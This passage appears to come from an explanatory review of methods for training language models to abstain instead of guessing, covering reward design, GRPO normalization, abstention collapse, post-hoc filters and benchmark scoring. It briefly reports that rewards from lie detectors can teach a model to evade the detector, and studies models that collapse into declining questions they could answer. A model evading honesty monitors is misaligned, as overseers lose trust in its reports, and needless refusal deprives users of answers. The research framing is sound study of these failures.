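A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so abstaining for a reward of −0.5 was no better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward rose, but Granite abstained more than the reward justified. With a reward of 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 15 out of every 21 right. Answers that accurate would score 0.43 points on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining in the last run, but Granite answered no questions in that run. These figures are rough because the test set had only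 about 100 questions.

The exam questions listed "I don't know" as an option, but on open-ended mathematics problems Granite had to produce the phrase itself. Jha and colleagues prompted it to do so unless it was certain, but before training it abstained on only 0.03% of problems. They drew eight samples per problem, so about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention. RL alone made Granite's answers to these problems more accurate but never taught it to abstain.

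They then tried supervised warm starts, in which the model first learns to say "I don't know" from demonstrations. One version replaced a random 30% of the target answers with that phrase. The other followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong.

| Granite on mathematics | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
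| Before training | – | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | 46% |
| RL alone | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Random warm start, then RL | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| Matched warm start, then RL | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |

Both warm starts gave RL some abstentions to learn from, but the answers that remained were less accurate than those of the model that never abstained. The matched version did worse than the random one, even though its targets took account of what the model knew. Jha and colleagues attribute this to how often each model abstained after the supervised stage, about 60% of the time with matched targets and 30% with random ones, and say RL could not undo the damage. The supervised stage probably harmed Granite's mathematics as well, since the matched model got only 25% right in a run where it answered almost everything because the penalty for abstaining was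 0.95 points, nearly as large as the penalty for an error.

A warm start should therefore make the model abstain often enough for abstentions to be sampled, but not by default. Jha and colleagues suggest using fewer "I don't know" targets, perhaps 10–30% of the data.

Building earlier test results into the reward can also hurt performance. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked a question as unknown if all were wrong. In one version of their reward, abstaining on such a question earned 1 and any other response earned −1. The model's score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 32.7 with this reward and 37.2 with the simpler one. Wei and colleagues attribute the lower score to the fixed labels, which went out of date as the model learned.

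### How the algorithm can erase the penalty

Most of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Like the simple policy-gradient method in the Boardwalk example, it subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same question. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ_R

R_i is the response's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward, and σ_R is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. Subtracting the average is harmless here, but dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, which can remove the difference between a small penalty and a large one.

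If six of the eight responses in a group are "I don't know" and two are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives an average reward of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. A penalty of 9 makes both nine times as large, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The table compares this group with one that contains all three outcomes.

| Group of eight | Response | Divided by σ: penalty 1 | Divided by σ: penalty 9 | Average subtracted only: penalty 1 | Average subtracted only: penalty 9 |
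|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | "I don't know" | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +2.25 |
| | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | Right | +0.90 | +0.65 | +0.75 | +2.75 |
| | "I don't know" | −0.30 | +0.42 | −0.25 | +1.75 |
| | Wrong | −1.51 | −1.72 | −1.25 | −7.25 |

He and colleagues prove that in any group with only two different rewards, if a share ρ of the responses gets the higher one, the advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for those responses and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the rest. Neither expression contains the penalty. In groups with all three outcomes the penalty still matters, and in the example it determines whether training encourages or discourages abstention. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually most groups contained just one outcome, which gives no signal.

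The same division distorts training on stated probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division pushes models towards overconfident predictions, and that subtracting the average without dividing avoids this. According to *AlphaBet* (2026), the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### A cut-off that the user can set

The missing penalty explains an earlier failure. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model to follow any cut-off a user put in the prompt. They drew a random cut-off for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The trained model, a version of Qwen3-4B, declined equally often regardless of the cut-off. It declined too often even at a cut-off of 0, where wrong answers carried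 no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that random cut-offs made the training signal too noisy, and they switched to training the model to state its confidence.

He and colleagues reproduced the failure and then fixed it with a method they call RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets). It makes three changes. RLEC subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty has a larger effect. That creates a new difficulty, because the penalty for a target p is p/(1 − p), which is 9 for a target of 0.9 and 99 for a target of 0.99. Questions with high targets would then dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b, which gives

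- (1 − p)^b for a right answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −p(1 − p)^(b−1) for a wrong answer

With a target of 0.9, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −9 when b is 0. When b is 1, the scores are 0.1 and −0.9, so the ratio and the cut-off stay the same. The last change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets a strong signal at first and smaller, more stable updates later.

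They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and on questions with some of the source text removed, using targets from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, as the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect with the methods of Wu and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues had designed theirs for a single fixed penalty.

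Further runs support the explanation. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention rates for different targets became nearly identical. With b fixed at 0, the rates separated early but swung sharply, and with b fixed at 1, they did not separate on the validation questions. However, overall scores on the final benchmarks were broadly similar for every choice of b, so the schedule for b seems to matter less than removing the division.

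RLEC made the model respond to the target, but the model did not always reach it. The 81% is below the highest target of 90%, and the shortfall was much larger on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model got about 5% right when it had to answer, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model trained with ordinary RL. The reward now conveyed the right penalty, but the model still could not pick out the few facts it knew.

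### When a model stops answering

A developer can keep the penalty intact and still end up with a model that declines everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how this can happen even on questions the model knows. If a is the probability that the model answers and λ is the penalty, the push on its decision to answer is proportional to

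a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q(x) − λ]

The part in square brackets is the average reward for answering. It is positive on a question the model knows well, so a should rise. But the model doesn't learn about each question separately. If it gets most of the training questions wrong, training makes it less likely to answer in general, and a falls on the known questions too. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so by then the signal that would restore its answers has almost disappeared.

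Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the pull of the usual penalty weakens by the same factor, so it may not prevent such extremes. In their analysis, the collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, which a large penalty for wrong answers makes more likely. The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

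They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of questions it knew well and questions it mostly got wrong. On 500 new questions that it knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the questions it mostly got wrong, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

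These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so removing that step doesn't prevent the collapse. Keeping it causes another problem once answers are rare. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Answering then has a positive expected advantage whenever q(x) is above 0.5, even if the developer set a penalty of 9 to get a cut-off of 0.9. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, for which 0.5 is the intended cut-off, so this distortion would not have affected their results.

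In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed reward for expressing uncertainty can leave a model abstaining on almost no mathematics problems or on all of them. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for expressing uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, which got about 75% right before training, kept answering almost every problem. Llama-3.1-8B got about 19% right, and with an uncertainty reward of 0.5 or more, its abstention rate rose to 100% during training. Some of that abstention was correct, since a reward of 0.5 means the model should decline any problem it would probably get wrong, but it also declined problems it could solve.

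Their remedy calculates advantages separately for definite answers and abstentions. It also raises the reward for abstaining when the group contains many errors, and lowers it when the model abstains on problems it often gets right. After this training, 28% of Llama's definite answers were right, up from 19%, and it answered more usefully than with any of the fixed rewards. But the reward no longer corresponds to a fixed penalty for an error, so the developer can't say in advance what cut-off the model will learn.

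*TIAR* (2026) shows why a separate calculation may be necessary. It sets the reward for abstaining at 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the model's estimated accuracy on the question. On hard questions, this reward raises the group's average reward, which reduces the advantage of a right answer. Simply inserting the reward into GRPO lowered accuracy by 0.76%.

A developer can also start with rewards that favor answering. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards that give credit for one response, such as "I don't know", without checking it. In one test on school mathematics problems, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, and it kept answering if an abstention earned less than 70% of the reward for a right answer. The best policy depends on q(x) for each question, but whether training collapsed into always abstaining depended mainly on the model's average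 success rate.

That rate can improve during training, so Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a high reward for attempts at first and lowering it once the model succeeds more often. They tried this on logic puzzles, where the unchecked response was a claim that a conclusion follows from given facts. In three runs, the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow. Models trained with the lower reward from the start did so on at most 47%.

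### When the scorer doesn't know either

A reward model is usually a language model with gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that, like other fine-tuned models, it makes blind guesses about what it doesn't know. They trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct answers, the reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones, and when they were all wrong answers, it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as wrong.

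Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by accepting invented facts than by rejecting true ones. During RL, the first mistake teaches the writing model to invent more, and the second teaches it to leave out things it could have said.

They compared two reward models for training Llama 2 7B to write biographies and summaries of films and books. An automated checker called FActScore scored sample responses, giving 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. It was too slow and expensive to score every response during RL, so the reward models learned to predict its scores.

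The standard reward model learned from responses written by GPT-3.5. Some of these contained true facts that the reward model, also built on Llama 2 7B, could not verify, so it learned that unfamiliar claims often score well. The conservative reward model learned from responses written by Llama 2 7B. Subjects unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, which mostly got them wrong. The reward model therefore learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

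| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained by RL with the conservative reward model generated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. The RL model correctly described the work as featuring puppets, but wrongly called it a series of short films.

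### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A single score for a long response gives little information about which parts the model knew. Schulman pointed out that ChatGPT's responses are seldom entirely wrong and usually mix true and false statements, in extreme cases with one error in a hundred lines of code. Scoring each claim separately makes the reward more precise. In Kang and colleagues' scoring, a response with 18 true claims and two false ones earns 30 points, but would earn 36 without the false ones.

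As with short answers under these rewards, a claim with probability q of being true adds 5q − 3 points on average, so the model should include it only if q is above 0.6.

How the developer combines the scores determines how much the model should say. Suppose a model could make five claims with a q of 0.95, five with 0.7 and five with 0.3.

| Claims included | Average total score | Expected share of claims that are true |
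|---|---|---|
| One claim with q = 0.95 | 1.75 | 95% |
| All five with q = 0.95 | 8.75 | 95% |
| Those five and the five with q = 0.7 | 11.25 | 82.5% |
| All fifteen | 3.75 | 65% |

The total is highest with ten claims. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the model does no better with five safe claims than with one, and every less certain claim lowers its score, so this reward encourages very short answers. The total encourages long ones, because each obvious statement, such as that a footballer played football, earns almost 2 points. Neither reward measures whether the response is useful. Schulman also mentioned this difficulty, along with statements that are misleading but not strictly false.

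When a model doesn't know the details of a subject, it should sometimes say less. Describing the film *The Whales of August*, Kang and colleagues' SFT model named a town, two sisters and the actresses who played them. After RL with the conservative reward model, it said only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid omissions by having the model keep its whole response and flag the claims it doubted. They used mathematical solutions, where deleting a step would break the argument. Nobody had labelled the steps as right or wrong, so they derived the training signal from whether the final answer was correct. The model's confidence in each step was still informative, but flagging steps improved the ratio of right to wrong much less than letting the model decline whole problems.

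### Rewards from internal signals

Developers can also base rewards partly on a model's hidden states, using a probe or a lie detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that this can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The outcome depended partly on the detector's accuracy and on how far training let the model drift from its starting point. In a small experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze used a reward read from Qwen3-8B's hidden states to teach the model to express doubt about invented people. Early versions, which put no upper limit on the reward, also led the model to deny knowing real people.

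## How well do trained models judge when to abstain?

RL with a penalty for errors usually makes a model give fewer wrong answers, but that alone doesn't show that the model has learned when to abstain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. If it instead declines a random half of them, it will give about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The number of wrong answers has halved, but each answer is as likely to be wrong as before, and the model has withheld about 30 right answers.

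A model can also look reliable by declining to answer nearly every question. In Artificial Analysis's ranking on the original AA-Omniscience test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 1% of the questions it didn't get right. GPT-6 Astra, however, had the highest overall score.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage and risk together describe the trade-off better. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example above, random abstention cuts coverage from 100% to 50% but leaves risk at 40%.

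In their 2026 study of abstention without abstention training, Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong and 4.95% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about.

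Any single score has to put a value on abstention. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers counts it as a right one, and the difference between the two counts it as halfway between right and wrong. A fairer comparison holds coverage, the share of questions answered, fixed. If one model answers half the questions, the tester keeps the other model's answers only for the half it is most confident about, then compares the two models' risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

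### What TruthRL achieves

Later studies often use TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' method with a penalty of 1 for errors, as a baseline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, then tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows averages over all four datasets without retrieved documents. Coverage and risk are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

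| Training | Llama: coverage | Llama: risk | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 85% | 62% | 84% | 73% |
| SFT on correct answers | 100% | 75% | 100% | 79% |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" targets | 53% | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| RL that scores abstention as an error | 100% | 63% | 99% | 71% |
| TruthRL | 52% | 40% | 32% | 41% |

SFT on correct answers made both models answer everything and raised their risk, as Schulman's account predicts. R-Tuning cut Llama's wrong answers from 53% to about 33% of all questions but didn't lower its risk, so abstaining at random would have done as well. Either the model chose badly when to abstain, or the supervised training made its answers worse and cancelled the benefit of choosing well. TruthRL answered about as many questions as R-Tuning and got far fewer of them wrong.

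That caution reduced Llama's correct answers to 31% of all questions after TruthRL, compared with 37% after RL that scored an abstention as an error. But on CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, even with documents, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the models that had learned always to answer were wrong nearly every time.

Some of TruthRL's improvement had little to do with abstention. On questions that name two candidates and ask, for example, which is larger, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and right answers rose by about 19 percentage points, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

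### Better answers or better choices?

Zhang and colleagues found a way to separate these two effects. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 40 questions, including 34 that it used to get wrong. On the 60 it still answers, it has corrected six old mistakes and made two new ones. That leaves 50 − 34 − 4 = 12 errors, a risk of 20%. A filter that withheld the same 40 answers from the original model would leave 16 errors, a risk of 27%. In general, at coverage c,

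risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original error rate. G_ans is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given, 4/60 in the example. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong, 34/40 in the example.

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions, without documents. For comparison, they withheld the least confident answers of the original models, before this training, until both versions answered the same share of questions. When they measured confidence by the probability of the answer's words, the original models had been wrong on 59.5% of the declined questions. This rose to 74.8% with P(True), the model's own assessment of its answer, and to 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers. The figure for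 TruthRL was 84.3%.

TruthRL therefore taught the models to choose well which questions to answer, but no better than a good filter did for a model without abstention training. TruthRL's average risk was still lower, 26.9% against 31.3% for the semantic-entropy filter, because the trained models gave better answers. The filter's success fits the evidence that models have usable signals of their own uncertainty before any abstention training. TruthRL trained the models to act on these signals within a single response, whereas semantic entropy needed ten extra samples per question.

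### Train for accuracy, then filter

If better answers account for the difference, a developer could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). During RL, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets −1, so the model learns to always answer. A separate confidence estimator then decides whether the user sees the answer. In the table, this estimator is a probe on the model's hidden states. Each row gives the average risk over the nine pairs of model and question set, measured at the same coverage as the method in the first column.

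| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Probe on the original model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

TAPS had a mean risk 8.1 points below R-Tuning and 9.4 below UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. A filter on the original model already beat both. TAPS beat TruthRL by an average of 1.5 points and won 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all of this advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where TAPS was 5.1 points better. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two, by an average of 0.3 points.

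Accuracy training can also damage the signals a filter uses. It raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting, but for Llama it often made word probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it after training.

The clearest advantage of TAPS is that a developer can change its coverage by moving a threshold. With TruthRL, the three rewards for abstaining should lead a model to decline when its chance of being right is below 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, yet coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine settings. In further runs with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, even though a reward of −0.9 should lead a model to decline only when its chance of being right is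 below 5%. Raising the reward further had little effect on coverage.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes to this, since it can make a gap of 0.1 between two rewards count as much as a gap of 1. RLEC, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test, removes that division, and its coverage did respond to the target. Coverage also moved more in Wei and colleagues' own runs on CRAG with documents, falling from 85% to 76% to 66% as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5. Poor control may therefore come from particular training set-ups rather than from abstention training itself.

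### A learned selector and a small RL experiment

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above τ. The paper tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which had appeared in RL training.

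Their selector was a copy of the same model, fine-tuned to judge answers using 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The simpler alternative filtered answers by the original model's P(True), rescaled on separate questions to improve its calibration. The table combines the results for both thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk | NQ-Open: score |
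|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold in its prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Best RL variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. At the 0.65 threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the P(True) filter's. At 0.85, the P(True) filter answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered about a fifth and got 11.3% of those wrong.

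The four RL variants differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the penalty depended on the threshold in the prompt. None of these choices consistently improved results across three training runs. The best variant answered more TriviaQA questions than the P(True) filter at slightly lower risk, but it scored worse because it hardly responded to the threshold. Its coverage fell by only two points when the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85.

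This is weak evidence against RL because there was so little training. Each of Terven and colleagues' runs used 504 questions and about 12,000 sampled responses. Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL runs drew on the same two sources but used 10,000 questions and about 400,000 responses each. Terven and colleagues also used no supervised warm start, and they say their results don't rule out teaching abstention with RL.

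Their earlier experiments give clearer support for penalising errors. They compared RL using the threshold-based score with RL that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions. With three models and two question sets, the penalty improved the score substantially, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, though the later refinements did not reliably help.

### Prompting alone

Prompting is the only option for a developer who can't retrain a model or read its hidden states. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, told them the points for each outcome, and gave them five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 70%. The points appeared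 only in the prompt and were not used for training. After each abstention, a second prompt made the model guess, which showed whether it would have got the question wrong.

On PopQA, the researchers compared I-CALM with ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number of top-ranked answers. I-CALM lowered risk from 57.1% to 51.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 33.0% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but raised it from 32.3% to 35.5% for GPT-5 mini. I-CALM did avoid the excessive abstention that simpler prompts can cause. When a prompt merely told Llama that it could say "I don't know", it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

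Zong and colleagues measured how well a model chose which questions to decline. They added the share of would-be wrong answers it withheld to the share of would-be right answers it gave, then subtracted 1. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. They report an average improvement of 28.7% over ranking by confidence, but the score rose 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini, and fell 8% for GPT-5 mini.

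The models also didn't follow the answering threshold that the points implied. A model that answered only when it was more than 70% likely to be right would have a risk below 30%, and none of the three had a risk that low. In another test with GPT-5 mini, risk stayed at about 42% when the announced penalty rose from 1 to 100, although at a penalty of 100 it made sense to answer only when the model was more than 99% likely to be right.

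Training appears to work much better than I-CALM on similar models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B trained with TruthRL answered 43% of PopQA questions with a risk of 28%, while Llama-3-8B with I-CALM answered 45% with a risk of 52%. The comparison is rough because the first model is a newer version and was trained on other PopQA questions. But even without such training, Llama-3.1-8B with a semantic-entropy filter had a risk of 38% at the same coverage as TruthRL.

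### Should the model or a filter decide?

A filter is most useful when users differ in how much risk they will accept, because one model can serve both a pub quiz and a pharmacist with a different threshold for each. The developer can replace the filter without retraining the model, and can inspect the answers it withheld. The model also can't collapse into declining everything, since it never learns to decline. A selector can also save time. Terven and colleagues' three selector runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 RL runs.

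All of these tests used short answers, which suit a filter because it can show or hide each one. A long answer usually mixes known facts with guesses, and a model trained to recognise what it doesn't know can leave out or flag only the guesses. It also keeps this ability when someone runs it without the developer's filter, whereas the model inside TAPS would then answer every question, because its training scored an abstention the same as a mistake.

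A developer can combine the two, but a filter can't recover an answer that the model never gave. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the combination performed about as well as TAPS. On the other two datasets, it was sometimes better at low coverage, but TAPS was better near the highest coverage that both reached.

Models sometimes decline questions they could have answered correctly. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled more responses to questions that Llama-3-8B had declined. For some questions, more than half of the answers it then gave were right, and for a few, nearly all were. The questions came with documents, so the abstentions may reflect low confidence in those documents rather than in the model's memory.

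CalibraRL tries to correct this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses to the same question. With its default settings, each abstention earns about +0.31 if the group of responses contains one right answer and three wrong ones, and about −0.31 if it contains three right answers and one wrong one. The reward therefore discourages the model from declining questions that it usually gets right.

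Like RL, a probe or selector learns from a particular model's graded answers, so no human writer has to guess what the model knows.

### New question sets

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each model on questions from the same set, which helps both TruthRL and the filters. Users' questions are less predictable, so Wei and colleagues' results are more informative, because they trained their models only on CRAG and also tested them on other sets. Without documents, Llama answered 55% of the questions in CRAG but 24% of those in MuSiQue, which require several facts. More caution was appropriate on these harder questions, but 66% of the answers it gave were wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored better by declining every question. The same was true of Qwen on MuSiQue and Natural Questions.

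Terven and colleagues' selector had a similar problem when it moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. It still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for P(True). But its probabilities were too high for the new questions. At the 0.65 threshold, 46% of the answers it let through were marked wrong, and any share above 35% loses points.

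Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. The researchers reviewed 150 responses and found that the automatic grader had marked 40 correct ones as wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these errors raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004. This is close enough to zero that always abstaining may not be better, but it isn't good evidence that answering is worthwhile either.

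A model trained to abstain can also start declining questions it could already answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama solved 83.0% before training. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. After TruthRL, which uses RL, it declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so it had learned to abstain more selectively than a model that is reluctant to answer in general.

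### How the leading models compare

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1 has 3,000, after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so always abstaining scores 0. When the benchmark launched, leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the current results for version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

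Most of that score comes from knowledge. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% without a full answer. A model with the same accuracy that never declined would score 58, so abstaining adds nine points. Fable 5.2's coverage is about 91% and its risk about 13%. Gemini 4 Carbon's coverage is about 63% and its risk about 7%, based on figures published in October, although it may have faced a slightly different set of questions.

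Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is preferable depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a penalty of 1 per error, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon about 53. Carbon overtakes it at a penalty of about 3, and at a penalty of 9 Fable 5.2 would score below zero. These calculations assume that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes. They also can't show which model judges its own knowledge better, because nobody has compared the two at the same coverage.

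A new model can answer more questions without getting better at judging which ones to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original test correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6%. That is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which left the overall score unchanged.

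The company's hallucination rate can also make a model that knows a lot look worse than one that knows little. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 25%, or 10 errors out of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still makes 10 errors, but the rate doubles to 50% because only 20 questions remain that it didn't get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's general ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, so a major ranking now gives some credit for declining to guess.

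Scores on SimpleQA Verified are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, but accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page also reports accuracy, although the grader records abstentions separately. Google's official score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on those attempted. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its score is 2C/(N + A). One more guess therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than about half the current score. For example, a model that scores 70% gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 35%.
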